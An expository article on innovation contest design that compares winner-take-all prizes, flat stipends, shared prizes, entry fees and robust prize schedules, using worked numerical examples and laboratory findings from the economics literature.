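# Paying Every Entrant or Only the Winner: Contest Design for Parallel Teams with One Goal

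## The sponsor's problem and the ways to pay

In an innovation contest, a sponsor names a goal, lets several teams work on it at the same time, and makes at least some of the money depend on how they finish. Governments and companies have run such contests for centuries. *Prizes and Lemons* (Ding and Wolfstetter, 2009) cites the £20,000 that the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a method of finding longitude at sea. *Acquisition Reform* (Fullerton, Linster and colleagues, 1999) cites the Rainhill Trials of 1829, in which a British railway company offered £500 for the best locomotive, and the 1991 fly-off that won Lockheed the contract for the F-22 fighter. Economists call the study of such contests contest design. A central question is whether to pay every team that enters, pay only the best or the first, or combine the two approaches.

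Suppose a sponsor has a budget of 100 and wants one working result, which five teams could attempt. Each team counts as a single decision-maker, whatever its size. The prize schedule lists the payments by rank, from first place to last. Under winner-take-all, the schedule is 100, 0, 0, 0, 0. People use "paying everyone" to describe three quite different alternatives to this.

### Three meanings of paying everyone

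The simplest scheme is a flat payment, also known as a stipend or show-up fee, which gives every entrant the same sum whatever its result. Our sponsor could give each team 20 and keep nothing back for a winner. It could also combine a flat payment with a winner's prize, giving each entrant 10 and the best another 50, for a schedule of 60, 10, 10, 10, 10. The last-place prize, meaning what the lowest-ranked entrant receives, is then 10, the same as the flat payment. Five equally good teams expect 20 each under winner-take-all, the flat payment alone or the mixture, but the gain from finishing first instead of last is 100 under winner-take-all, 50 under the mixture and zero under the flat payment alone.

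Letina and Schmutzler, in *Inducing Variety*, model a mixture of this kind, in which the buyer subsidizes both suppliers and pays a further price to the one whose work she selects. Fu, Lu and Lu (2012), in *Incentivizing R&D*, split one budget between a prize and subsidies, and find that the sponsor should shift money from the prize to the subsidies as the innovation gets harder. In their model, however, the subsidies make the firms more efficient at research, so the result does not apply directly to a stipend that a team may spend as it likes.

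Equal sharing splits the prize equally among all the teams that succeed by the deadline, and teams that fail get nothing. If the prize is 100, a single successful team gets all of it, while two successful teams get 50 each. If no team succeeds, the sponsor keeps the money.

The third arrangement is payment along the way, where the sponsor covers costs, pays for milestones, or sends each team a regular sum while the work goes on. *Designing Dynamic Research Contests* (Benkert and Letina, 2020) studies the regular sum, in a design where every team receives a constant payment each period until the sponsor stops the contest and pays a final prize. Suppose each of the five teams gets 1 per period and the final prize is 50. The budget of 100 then lasts ten periods, and a sponsor who stops after four spends 20 + 50 = 70. The final prize motivates the teams. The regular payments are meant to give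 the sponsor a reason to stop once it has a good enough result, because every further period costs another 5.

Benkert and Letina prove that this design is best for the sponsor in their model. *Incentivizing innovation* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the work, notes that if the regular payments are too generous, a team that has solved the problem may withhold the solution for a period or two and keep collecting them.

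For a goal that a team either reaches or misses, the schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme, budget of 100 | No team succeeds | One team succeeds | Two teams succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 20 to each of the five | 20 to each of the five | 20 to each of the five |
| Equal sharing | nothing | 100 to that team | 50 to each of the two |
| Winner-take-all, first success wins | nothing | 100 to that team | 100 to the earlier one |
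| Mixture: 10 each, 50 to the first | 10 to each of the five | 60 to that team, 10 to the rest | 60 to the earlier one, 10 to the rest |

### Tournaments and races

"Winner" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the best team or the first. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) uses a distinction that the economist Curtis Taylor drew in 1995. A tournament has a fixed deadline, and the best result on that date wins. A race has a fixed standard, and the first team to reach it wins. The sponsor of a tournament knows when it will get a result but not how good it will be, while the sponsor of a race knows how good the result will be but not when, or whether, it will come. If all five entries are poor, the sponsor of a plain tournament still pays the full 100 to the best of them, whereas the sponsor of a race pays nothing unless a team reaches the standard.

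Races and tournaments go wrong in different ways. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD-by-mail company, offered $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations. A team won the prize, but Netflix did not use the winning method because the gain in accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. The company had run a race to a standard that omitted things it cared about. A tournament would have let it examine the entries before choosing, but a tournament deadline can fall before anyone has solved the problem, or so long afterwards that a finished solution goes unused in the meantime. A sponsor can run the wrong kind of contest even if it splits the money correctly.

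### Why hold a contest at all

A sponsor who wants research done could hire a firm and pay it for its work, or pay on delivery according to the quality of the result. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) argues that both contracts often fail. The sponsor cannot observe how much research the firm does, so it cannot pay for effort. A court cannot verify how good the result is, so a promise to pay for quality is hard to enforce. *Research Tournament and Competition Effect* (Kim, 2012) explains that courts seldom have the expertise to value a technical project.

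A tournament avoids this difficulty because a court only has to check whether the sponsor has paid the fixed sum it promised to one of the entrants, which anyone can see. Quality still decides who wins, since the sponsor judges the entries itself and has no reason to judge them dishonestly. Letina and Schmutzler note that the buyer in a fixed-prize tournament owes the same amount whichever supplier she picks, so she picks the better one. If a sponsor instead promised a single firm 100 for excellent work and 20 for mediocre work, it would save 80 by calling excellent work mediocre. The firm would foresee this and not bother to do excellent work.

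One condition on the argument is that innovators cannot profit by marketing the innovation themselves, which is the case Che and Gale (2003) consider in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*. If they can, the best work may never reach the contest. Ding and Wolfstetter give the example of John Wesley Hyatt, who invented celluloid after seeing an advertisement offering $10,000 for a substitute for ivory in billiard balls. He patented it in 1869 instead of claiming the prize, because he could also license it for many other products.

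The argument is also weaker for races than for tournaments. A court could check whether a firm had achieved a 10 percent gain on a known measure of accuracy, so Netflix could have promised one firm $1 million on delivery. In that case, the reason to use several teams is instead that any single team may fail.

Taylor's two obstacles affect the choice between schemes. A sponsor can reimburse a team's costs only if it can observe them, and can pay for milestones only if an outsider can check them. A flat payment requires neither, but if the sponsor cannot observe effort, a team may enter and collect the payment without doing the work. Letina and Schmutzler avoid this problem in their basic model by assuming that a supplier who has joined cannot shirk, and they acknowledge that this assumption allows the buyer to secure effort with subsidies. Monitoring can also be expensive. Fullerton and colleagues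 cite a 1992 estimate that regulatory oversight took up about 40 percent of the US Defense Department's acquisition budget, which is why they saw tournaments as a way to save money.

### What the sponsor is after

No scheme is best for every sponsor. Suppose the five teams produce results worth 90, 30, 30, 30 and 20 under one scheme, and 60 each under another. A sponsor who will use only one entry cares about the best result and prefers the first scheme, 90 to 60. A sponsor who will use all five, such as a city commissioning five playgrounds, cares about average quality and prefers the second, 60 to 40. If the sponsor needs one result worth at least 80, only the first scheme produces it. If the threshold is 50, both schemes meet it, but the second produces four more passing results than the sponsor needs.

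Economists often use effort in place of quality. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) lists the aims that earlier studies gave their sponsors: the total effort of all contestants, the highest single effort, the combined effort of the top few, the number who take part, and the number who pass some threshold of effort. If the number of teams is fixed and quality is proportional to effort, maximizing total effort also maximizes average quality. A government might also want to limit the teams' costs, since it may count them as a loss to society. Kim measures social welfare as the expected value of the best innovation minus the participants' total expected spending on research.

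The best prize schedule can depend on the sponsor's aim. In *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) model a sponsor who has a fixed budget and can admit only the ablest applicants. A sponsor who wants the highest single effort should admit two contestants and give the whole budget to the winner. A sponsor who wants the most total effort should give equal prizes to everyone on the shortlist except whoever finishes last, provided that a contestant's cost rises in proportion to effort. For a shortlist of five and a budget of 100, the prizes would be 25, 25, 25, 25 and 0. The single zero ensures that no one is certain of a prize without making an effort. A second zero would reduce the effort worth making by lowering everyone's chance of a prize. The two aims call for different schedules only because the sponsor can turn applicants away. Earlier studies cited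 by Liu and colleagues found that winner-take-all is best for both aims when the sponsor lacks that power and costs are of the same kind.

The best choice of other contest features also depends on the sponsor's aim. Moldovanu and Sela (2004), in *Contest Architecture*, found that a sponsor who wants to maximize total effort should hold one grand contest, while one who wants the highest individual effort, and has enough competitors, should split them into two divisions whose winners then meet. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) finds that to maximize total effort, the sponsor should set a threshold and award the prizes by lottery among those who pass it, even if the sponsor can observe everyone's effort perfectly.

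Halac and colleagues give their sponsor yet another aim, the highest chance of at least one success, with no value placed on a second. If each of n teams succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each team succeeds with probability p = 0.2, one team gives the sponsor a 20 percent chance of success, five give 67 percent and ten give 89 percent. These figures do not hold if teams fail together, as they do when the goal is impossible or when they all rely on the same technical approach. Even when the figures hold, each added team raises the chance by less than the one before, so the second five add only 22 points. The sponsor also cannot treat p as fixed, because a team that expects less money may try less hard. Ten teams that each succeed with probability 0.1 give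 a 65 percent chance, slightly worse than five teams at 0.2.

### Each team's best reply

To predict a scheme's effects, the sponsor has to work out how teams will respond to the money and to each other. Economists do this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose each of five teams can make an attempt that costs it 15 and succeeds with probability 0.2, and the sponsor pays 100 to the first success. A team that tries alone expects to win 0.2 × 100 = 20. If three equally fast teams try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.488, so each expects to win 16.3. That is 1.3 more than the attempt costs, a surplus economists call a rent. If a fourth team joined, each would expect to win only 14.8 and would lose money on average. It is therefore an equilibrium for three teams to enter and two to stay out. A sponsor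 who counted on five teams and a 67 percent chance of success gets three teams and a 49 percent chance.

The sponsor could instead cut the prize to 75 and spend the other 25 on stipends of 5. If it can ensure that only teams doing the work collect the stipend, all five will try, since each expects 10.1 from the prize and 5 from the stipend, just above its cost of 15. The chance of success returns to 67 percent. If the sponsor cannot tell which teams are working, a team collects its 5 either way, and only the prize gives it a reason to work. A lone team would break even on an attempt (0.2 × 75 = 15) and a second would lose money, so at most one team tries and the chance of success is 20 percent or less. This split therefore does better than winner-take-all if the sponsor can observe effort, the first of Taylor's two obstacles, and worse if it cannot.

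The example leaves open which three teams work under winner-take-all. Most theorists avoid such questions by looking for a symmetric equilibrium, in which identical teams follow the same rule. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) do this in *Search Contests*, using a model close to Taylor's, though they correct Taylor on what happens as more teams enter. Each team pays for one attempt after another, every attempt yields a result of random quality, and the team decides when to stop. The best submitted result wins. How good a result a team should hold out for depends on its rivals' standards, which depend in turn on everyone else's. In equilibrium, all the teams use the same standard, and no team would gain by changing its own while the others kept theirs.

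Fullerton and colleagues tested whether people behave as Taylor's model predicts, using 103 undergraduates at the University of New Mexico. The students paid for random draws between 0 and 999, and the highest draw in each group won a prize. They knew the cost of a draw, the maximum number of draws and the number of rivals. Most followed a stopping rule, drawing until they had a number they were content with, but few used the predicted cutoff. Some stopped too early and others too late. These errors largely cancelled out, and average effort and winning draws came close to the theory. In the treatment with many competitors and many periods, however, the keenest players had time to overspend, and the group as a whole bought more draws than predicted. The experiment gives fair support for using equilibrium to predict group averages in a simple, short contest, but the students knew the odds of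 every draw, which research teams seldom do.

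## How the payment scheme changes effort

Once a team has entered a contest, it works harder if finishing higher would earn it more. Its effort therefore depends on the gaps between the prizes, and a flat payment to every entrant leaves those gaps unchanged. If a sponsor offers 100 to the best of five teams and then adds 10 for every team, the winner still gets 100 more than anyone else, so the extra 50 gives no team a reason to work harder. If the sponsor has only 100 to spend and takes the five payments out of the prize, the winner's advantage shrinks to 50 and effort falls.

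### What a flat payment costs in effort

The search model of Ozdenoren and Erkurt shows how far effort falls. Each team makes attempts, or draws, one at a time, and pays c for each. It can make as many as it likes, and stops when a draw clears a threshold, which is the same for all teams in equilibrium. The sponsor pays the teams by rank.

Consider a team whose latest result lies exactly at the threshold. Every rival will submit something better, so if the team stops now it finishes last and collects the last-place prize. Suppose it draws again, and let p be the probability that the new draw clears the threshold. A draw that does so is as good, on average, as any rival's submission, so the team is equally likely to finish at any rank and expects the average prize. If the draw fails, the team is no better off than before. One more draw is therefore worth p × (average prize − last-place prize)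 and costs c. At the threshold a team must be indifferent between stopping and continuing, which gives

p = c / (average prize − last-place prize).

If the threshold were lower, p would be larger and another draw would be worth more than it cost, so a team with a poor result would keep going. If the threshold were higher, another draw would cost more than it was worth.

Suppose the budget is 100, there are five teams and a draw costs 4. Under winner-take-all, the average prize is 20 and the last-place prize is zero, so p = 4/20 = 0.2. A team needs five draws on average to get an acceptable result, at a cost of 20. Together the five teams spend 100, the whole prize, and earn no rent. If the sponsor instead pays each team 10 and the winner a further 50, the average prize is still 20 but the last-place prize is 10, so p = 4/(20 − 10) = 0.4. Each team makes 2.5 draws on average, and total search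 spending falls to 50. Each team expects to keep 10, the amount of its flat payment.

The effect on the best result depends on how quality varies from draw to draw. If quality is uniform between 0 and 1, an acceptance rate of 0.2 means a threshold of 0.8. The best of five results above that threshold averages 0.967. An acceptance rate of 0.4 lowers the threshold to 0.6 and the average best result to 0.933. The table gives the same calculation for other ways of splitting the budget.

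| Flat payment to each team | Further prize for the winner | Chance a draw is accepted | Draws per team | Total search spending | Expected best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.20 | 5 | 100 | 0.967 |
| 5 | 75 | 0.27 | 3.75 | 75 | 0.956 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 50 | 0.933 |
| 15 | 25 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 25 | 0.867 |

Total search spending always equals the winner's further prize, so the teams keep all the flat payments as rent. A sponsor who offered a single prize of 50 and kept the other 50 would get the same search and expected result as one who spent that other 50 on flat payments. In this model, a sponsor who is sure of having five teams has no reason to pay them all. The case for paying them all must rest on something the model takes as given, such as whether five teams would enter.

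The loss in quality looks small in the table because uniform quality has a ceiling, and five teams get close to it even with little search. If quality instead follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has no upper limit, moving from winner-take-all to the mixture with flat payments of 10 lowers the expected best result by 18 percent, from 3.89 to 3.20. If very good results are more common still, so that the chance of a draw exceeding x falls only as 1/x², the drop is 29 percent. Under each payment scheme, the teams make the same number of draws for all three distributions, because the formula for p does not involve the distribution of quality. The losses differ because the sponsor gains more from extra draws when very good results are more common.

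A government that treats the teams' costs as a loss to society must weigh that gain against the spending. With uniform quality, winner-take-all raises search spending by 50 over the mixture and the expected best result by 0.033. The extra spending is worthwhile only if a full point of quality is worth more than 1,500. In line with this, Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that the socially efficient prize rises as the upper tail of quality gets thicker.

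Teams use up the whole prize only because they can keep drawing indefinitely. With a deadline, they may keep a rent even under winner-take-all. Suppose each of the five teams has time for two draws and submits the better one. The formulas in *Search Contests* imply that a team draws again if its first result is below about 0.86 on the uniform scale. On average, it spends about 7.5 and keeps about 12.5 of the 20 it expects to win. Total search spending is about 37, compared with 100 when the teams can search without limit.

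### Dividing the money among the upper ranks

In the unlimited-draw model, the sponsor can divide the money among the upper ranks however it likes without affecting the search. The schedules 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 and 25, 25, 25, 25, 0 all have an average prize of 20 and a last-place prize of zero, so all three lead to an acceptance rate of 0.2. This is because a team deciding whether to draw again would always finish last otherwise, and a successful draw is equally likely to lift it to any rank. A larger first prize adds as much to the value of coming first as it takes, in total, from the value of coming second or third. Replacing four prizes of 25 with five of 20 removes the penalty for finishing last, so teams no longer have any reason to search.

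The result requires that prizes never rise as rank falls, and it relies on unlimited draws. Under a deadline, some rivals may run out of draws before they reach the threshold. A team that stops at the threshold might then not finish last, so the size of the middle prizes can affect its decision.

Other models give different results for the upper ranks because they make different assumptions about ability, costs and luck. Most of them evaluate a prize schedule by the total effort it produces rather than by the best result.

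### When teams differ in ability

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how a sponsor should divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and proposed a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, call his answer somewhat arbitrary because he never said what the sponsor wanted. They assume the sponsor wants the most total effort. In their model, contestants differ in ability, and effort is easier for abler contestants. Each contestant knows only its own ability, and the highest effort always wins.

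A second prize makes contestants of middling ability try harder, because they are unlikely to come first but can now win money for coming second. The ablest contestant tries less hard, because the first prize is smaller and it loses less by coming second. Moldovanu and Sela prove that the effort lost from the ablest outweighs the effort gained from the rest, whatever the distribution of ability, if the cost of effort is linear (each extra unit costs the same) or concave (each extra unit costs less than the one before). In those cases, the sponsor should give all the prize money to the winner.

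One of their examples has three contestants, each equally likely to have any cost per unit of effort between 0.5 and 1. By their formulas, if the sponsor replaces a single prize of 100 with two prizes of 50, the strongest possible contestant, with a unit cost of 0.5, cuts its effort from 155 to 61. A weak contestant with a unit cost of 0.9 raises its effort from 4 to 19. Average effort falls from 45 to 39.

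Several prizes can work better than one if costs are convex, meaning that each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before. The ablest contestant is already working hard, so it cuts its effort relatively little when its incentive weakens. A weaker contestant starts from a low level and can add effort more easily. In the same example with quadratic costs, the best split of 100 between two prizes is about 63 and 37, which is much more equal than Galton's 75 and 25. By the paper's formulas, however, this split raises expected effort by only about 4 percent over a single prize. Moldovanu and Sela illustrate convexity with a contest run by the economist Avinash Dixit, who offered $20 to the student who kept clapping longest at the end of his game theory course. They report finding by experiment that pain is a highly convex function of clapping time, and they recommend several prizes.

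### When teams are identical and extra effort gets costlier

In *Turning Up the Heat*, Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) keep the convex costs but make the contestants identical. As in Moldovanu and Sela's model, the highest effort always wins. They find that more unequal prizes always discourage effort under these assumptions. Total effort is highest when everyone except the last-place contestant receives an equal prize.

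If a team settled on one predictable level of effort, a rival could outdo it by doing very slightly more, so in equilibrium the teams vary their effort at random. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (Ryvkin and Wu, 2026) gives equilibrium formulas for comparing the payment schemes directly. Suppose five teams compete for a budget of 100 and an effort of e costs e². A team spends 20 on average whether the sponsor pays 100 to the winner or 25 to each of the top four, but its spending varies much more under winner-take-all. Half the time it spends less than 6.25, and occasionally it spends nearly 100. With four equal prizes it never spends more than 25, and half the time it spends more than 23.4. Because cost rises faster than effort, the steadier spending produces more effort for the same money, an average of 4.4 with four equal prizes compared with 3.3 under winner-take-all.

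A sponsor who will use only the best entry should still choose winner-take-all here. The highest of the five efforts averages 7.1 under winner-take-all and 5.0 with four equal prizes, because the occasional bursts of very high effort that lower average effort also produce the best entry. Fang and colleagues suggest applications in organisations that benefit from everybody's effort, such as softer grading curves in schools and promotion systems with weaker incentives in firms.

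### When luck affects the ranking

Research teams with the same ability and effort can still get very different results. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) studies contests in which each result is the sum of effort and luck. The contestants are identical, have convex costs, and all choose the same effort in equilibrium, so luck alone decides the ranking. A little extra effort improves a team's rank only if a rival's result is just above its own. A gap between two prizes therefore encourages effort most at ranks where results tend to be close together.

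If luck has light tails, as in a normal or uniform distribution, very large strokes of luck are rare. The leading results tend to be close, so a little more effort can decide who wins, and the sponsor should give all the prize money to first place. If luck has heavy tails, the leader is often so far ahead that nobody could have caught up by working slightly harder. Results lower down are closer together, and the sponsor may do better to reward every rank but the last, so that teams compete to avoid it.

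Drugov and Ryvkin prove that winner-take-all is best if the failure rate of luck rises with the level of luck, and that equal prizes for all but the last entrant are best if it falls. The failure rate is the probability density of luck at a given level divided by the chance of exceeding that level. For the exponential distribution it is constant, and any schedule that pays nothing for last place does equally well. Last place earns nothing in every case, because a prize for finishing last weakens the incentive to avoid it.

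The payment scheme can make a large difference to effort. With five teams, quadratic costs and uniform luck, winner-take-all produces four times as much effort as four equal prizes. If luck instead follows a Pareto distribution, where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x, four equal prizes produce two and a half times as much effort as winner-take-all. With ten teams and the same Pareto luck, nine equal prizes produce five times as much effort as winner-take-all.

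Many distributions lie between these extremes, with a failure rate that first rises and then falls. In these cases the sponsor should give equal prizes to some of the leading teams, and the number of prizes grows with the number of entrants. If luck is symmetric, so good and bad luck of the same size are equally likely, the sponsor should reward fewer than half the teams, which means a single winner when there are four teams or fewer.

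The sponsor's aim matters less here than in the contests that Fang and colleagues study. Every team chooses the same effort and luck is added to it, so more effort raises the best result and the average result by the same amount. A sponsor who will use only one entry may therefore gain from rewarding several teams, provided that luck has heavy tails. Drugov and Ryvkin cite book sales and film ratings as examples of heavy-tailed outcomes, which suggests that outcomes for inventions might be heavy-tailed too. But their model requires heavy-tailed luck among rivals working on the same task, and sales figures across thousands of different books are only indirect evidence of that.

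A sponsor can also set a minimum standard and refuse to pay any team that falls short of it. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, find that the same division between types of luck applies. Winner-take-all is best when the failure rate rises, but when it falls, the sponsor should pay an equal share of the budget to every team that meets the standard, without ranking them. With five teams and a budget of 100, each would receive 20 for passing. In equilibrium, every team does just enough work to be sure of passing, so all five receive the same 20 they would get from a flat payment. Unlike under a flat payment, a team that did less work would risk losing its 20.

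### When the sponsor does not know what kind of luck to expect

Few sponsors could say whether luck in their contest has a rising or a falling failure rate. In *Robust Tournaments* (2026), Drugov and Ryvkin assume the sponsor knows only an upper limit on the entropy of luck, a measure of how spread out it is. They look for the schedule that guarantees the highest effort under any distribution within that limit.

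A schedule with a single gap between prizes is risky for such a sponsor. Winner-take-all works only if teams near the top are close together, and four equal prizes work best if teams near the bottom are close together. If the sponsor guesses wrong, few teams are near the rank where the prize changes, and effort is low. The robust schedule spreads the incentive over several ranks. It always has a distinct first prize and pays every rank except the last.

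For three teams and a budget of 100, the robust prizes are about 91, 9 and 0. For five they are 69, 13, 13, 5 and 0, and for ten the winner gets 43. The robust schedule therefore spreads the money more widely as the number of teams grows. If the cost of effort is quadratic, using winner-take-all instead lowers effort by at most 7.2 percent with three teams, 35.5 percent with four and 98.9 percent with ten. These maximums assume the kind of luck that reduces effort most under winner-take-all. If luck has light tails, winner-take-all still produces more effort than the robust schedule.

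### When teams dread losing

In the models so far, a sponsor who cares only about effort has no reason to pay a team that finishes last, unless that team has met a minimum standard. Ryvkin and Wu find a reason in loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Their contestants compare what they get with what they might have got, and can also stay out of the contest and receive nothing. The sponsor knows that costs are convex but not their exact shape, and chooses the prizes that guarantee the most effort.

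The best schedule gives equal prizes to everyone but the last, as in Fang and colleagues' model. Whether the last-place prize should also be positive depends on θ, the weight that contestants put on comparisons with other outcomes multiplied by how much more heavily they count losses than gains. Suppose the contestant has a chance P of getting the common higher prize, which exceeds the last-place prize by d. Its expected benefit above the last-place prize is then

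[P − θP(1 − P)] × d.

The first term is the expected gain in money and the second is the expected disappointment. If θ = 2 and P = 0.2, the bracket equals 0.2 − 0.32 = −0.12, so the contestant would prefer a guaranteed last-place prize to a chance at something better. If losing pays nothing, such a contestant may not compete. A small last-place prize makes competing more attractive but reduces the gap.

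The last-place prize should be zero when θ is at most 1 and positive when θ is higher. A contestant who counts losses three times as heavily as gains, and cares about these comparisons as much as about money, has θ = 2. For five such contestants and a budget of 100, the formulas give four prizes of 24.3 and a last-place prize of 2.7. Even then, each contestant enters with a probability of only 93 percent. A larger last-place prize would raise participation, but it would also weaken the incentive, and the sponsor would lose more effort than the extra entrants supplied.

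This justifies only a modest flat payment. At θ = 2, the five contestants' guaranteed payments of 2.7 each add up to 13.5 percent of the budget, and the rest depends on rank. It is also unclear how well a theory of personal disappointment describes a research team in a firm or university, where the people who decide whether to enter may not be the ones who would feel the loss.

### Winner-take-all and shared prizes in the laboratory

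Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, tested whether people work harder for a single prize than for a shared one. They recruited 144 undergraduates at Purdue University for twelve sessions. In each round the computer paired the students at random and gave each 100 experimental francs, worth 2.5 US cents apiece. Each student chose an effort between 0 and 100 and paid the square of that effort divided by 100, so an effort of 50 cost 25 francs and an effort of 100 cost 100. The computer multiplied each effort by a random number to get the student's performance, and the two students competed for a prize of 100 francs.

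Every student played 20 rounds under each of three schemes. In one, the better performance won the whole prize. In another, a lottery awarded the whole prize, with each student's chance of winning equal to their share of the pair's combined performance. In the third, the students divided the prize in proportion to performance, so a student with 60 percent of the combined performance received 60 francs. The random multiplier ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in half the sessions. In the other half it ranged from 0 to 2, which made luck more important. Sessions used the three schemes in different orders so that practice would not favour one of them.

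| Scheme | Luck | Predicted effort | Average effort | Average earnings (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance wins | Low | 70.7 | 62.4 | 6.7 |
| Lottery for the whole prize | Low | 34.6 | 51.3 | 19.7 |
| Proportional shares | Low | 34.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |
| Best performance wins | High | 50.0 | 51.2 | 20.8 |
| Lottery for the whole prize | High | 31.1 | 46.1 | 25.8 |
| Proportional shares | High | 31.1 | 42.4 | 28.9 |

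Effort was highest when the best performance won everything, as the theory predicts. It was 38 percent higher than under proportional shares when luck played a small role, and 21 percent higher when luck played a large one. Both differences were a little under half of what the theory predicted, mainly because students competing for a shared prize worked much harder than would have maximized their earnings.

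The lottery helps to separate the effect of having a single winner from the effect of a stronger link between effort and reward. It pays the whole prize to one student, but the expected return on effort is the same as under proportional shares, so a student who cared only about average earnings would choose the same effort under both. Students chose about 6 points more effort in the lottery when luck was low and about 4 more when it was high. In the low-luck sessions, therefore, most of the advantage of rewarding the best performance came from the stronger link, and the rest from having a single winner. When luck was high, the two contributed more equally.

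The additional effort reduced the students' earnings. With low luck, they earned an average of 6.7 francs a round when the best performance won, compared with 27.1 under proportional shares. Since each student received half the prize on average under either scheme, these figures imply that average spending on effort rose from 22.9 to 43.3 francs. Spending rose by 89 percent while effort rose by 38 percent, as expected with convex costs. Earnings also varied much more from round to round when one student took the whole prize.

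The experiment compared two ways of rewarding performance and did not include a flat payment. A student who shared the prize could still earn more by working harder, unlike a team on a stipend. With only two contestants, the experiment also could not test how to divide money among the upper ranks.

Cason and colleagues also ran a contest with no prize gap. The students competed under the best-performance rule for a prize of zero, so any effort only cost them money. About 58 percent made some effort anyway, although two-fifths of those chose an effort of 10 or less, which cost no more than one franc. The students who tried hardest for the zero prize also tended to try harder in the contests for money. Some teams on a flat payment may also work for the sake of winning, if the sponsor announces who came first. The theoretical models omit this motive, so they probably understate how much effort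 remains when the money does not depend on rank.

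## Who enters, and how many teams to admit

The search example in the last section assumed that five teams would take part, and under that assumption a flat payment did not benefit the sponsor. Real teams choose whether to enter, and entering takes time and money even before their first attempt. They have to read the rules, hire people, buy equipment and turn down other work.

Suppose each team in the example pays 8 to set up, plus 4 per draw. Under winner-take-all, five teams only break even on the search, so each loses 8 overall. Under the mixture, which pays every team 10 and the best team another 50, the flat payment covers each team's set-up cost and leaves it 2 ahead.

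Teams that expect to lose 8 will not all enter under winner-take-all. Having fewer entrants does not help them much. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that with unlimited search, the expected payoff equals the last-place prize whenever two or more teams enter, so two entrants would lose 8 each, just as five would. If teams can see who else has entered, one enters and the rest stay out. The lone team has no one to beat, so it submits its first draw, whose quality averages 0.5, and earns a profit of 88. With the flat payment, all five enter and the best result averages 0.933.

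The case for a stipend is weaker when teams have less opportunity to compete the prize away. If each team has time for only two draws, five teams keep about 12.5 each under winner-take-all. That exceeds the set-up cost by 4.5, so they would enter without a stipend.

### The case for charging teams to enter

More entrants do not always produce a better winning entry. *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) studies a contest among equally able teams. Each team decides whether to enter and how good an entry to produce, without seeing what the others do. Even the poorest entry costs something, and the teams care only about their average profit.

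Take five potential entrants, a prize of 100 for the best entry, an entry cost of 8 and a cost of 1 for each unit of quality. If all five were certain to enter, a team with a minimal entry would come last and lose 8. In the symmetric equilibrium, therefore, each team enters with a probability p below one. A minimal entry wins only if the other four stay out, and it has to break even, so

100(1 − p)^4 = 8,

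which gives p = 0.47. A better entry also wins when rivals enter with something worse. If x is the probability that a given rival enters with quality above q, an entry of quality q breaks even when 100(1 − x)^4 = 8 + q. Entrants choose their quality at random between 0 and 92, and all of them expect a profit of zero.

The same formulas apply if the sponsor adds a flat payment, or charges a fee and passes it on to the winner. The three schemes below each cost the sponsor 95.7 on average. Winner-take-all costs less than 100 on average because sometimes nobody enters.

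| Scheme | Chance each team enters | Chance nobody enters | Expected set-up spending | Expected total quality | Expected best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to every entrant, a further 83 to the best | 56% | 1.6% | 22.6 | 73.2 | 43.1 |
| 100 to the best | 47% | 4.3% | 18.7 | 77.0 | 47.7 |
| 4 from every entrant, 111 to the best | 43% | 6.2% | 17.1 | 78.7 | 50.1 |

Since entrants expect no profit under any of these schemes, on average the sponsor's payments equal the teams' spending. The flat payment draws in more teams, so more of that spending goes on set-up and less on quality. It also shrinks the gain from winning, which lowers the quality each entrant aims for. A wider choice of entries does not make up for this. The fee has the opposite effects, but it raises the risk that nobody will enter.

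Ghosh and McAfee prove a general version of this result. Among schedules with the same expected payout and no entry fee, winner-take-all gives the highest expected best quality. The proof requires that the percentage increase in cost from one more unit of quality never grows as quality rises. If that percentage strictly falls, charging a small entry fee and returning it to the winner raises the expected best quality further. Costs that rise linearly with quality satisfy both conditions. A fixed cost plus the square of quality does not, because the percentage increase grows at low qualities, so the theorem does not settle that case.

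If each extra unit of quality raises cost by a constant percentage and the budget is large, subsidizing entry raises the average quality of entries but not the quality of the best one. A sponsor might therefore pay entrants a stipend if it will use every entry, but not if it wants only the best one.

The flat payment did so well in the search example because the lone team knew it had no rivals and stopped after one draw. In Ghosh and McAfee's model, entrants choose their quality before they know how many rivals they have, so a team that turns out to be alone has usually done some work. A sponsor who can keep the number of entrants secret therefore has less need for a stipend.

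In *Contests with entry fees*, Duffy, Matros and Valencia (2022) had 120 subjects compete in pairs or threes for a prize of 100 points, with entry fees ranging from 0 to 110. Each subject decided whether to enter and how much to bid, and an entrant's chance of winning was their share of the total bids. The organizer's revenue was the fees plus the bids. In theory, the organizer should set the highest fee at which everyone still enters, which is 100/n² for n players, or 25 for pairs and 11 for threes.

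Entry and bids both tended to fall as the fee rose, as the theory predicts. But the subjects bid more than predicted at every fee, and they entered more often than predicted when the fee was high. Of the fees tried with groups of three, 40 raised the most money, although the theory predicts that each player will enter only about half the time at that fee. People may therefore tolerate higher fees than the models suggest.

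The experiment is only a partial test of Ghosh and McAfee's proposal, because the organizer kept the fees instead of adding them to the prize, and the experiment measured revenue rather than the quality of the best entry. Duffy and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Hammond and co-authors in which the winner received the fees. In that experiment, with two players of differing ability, the fee that theory recommended maximized revenue.

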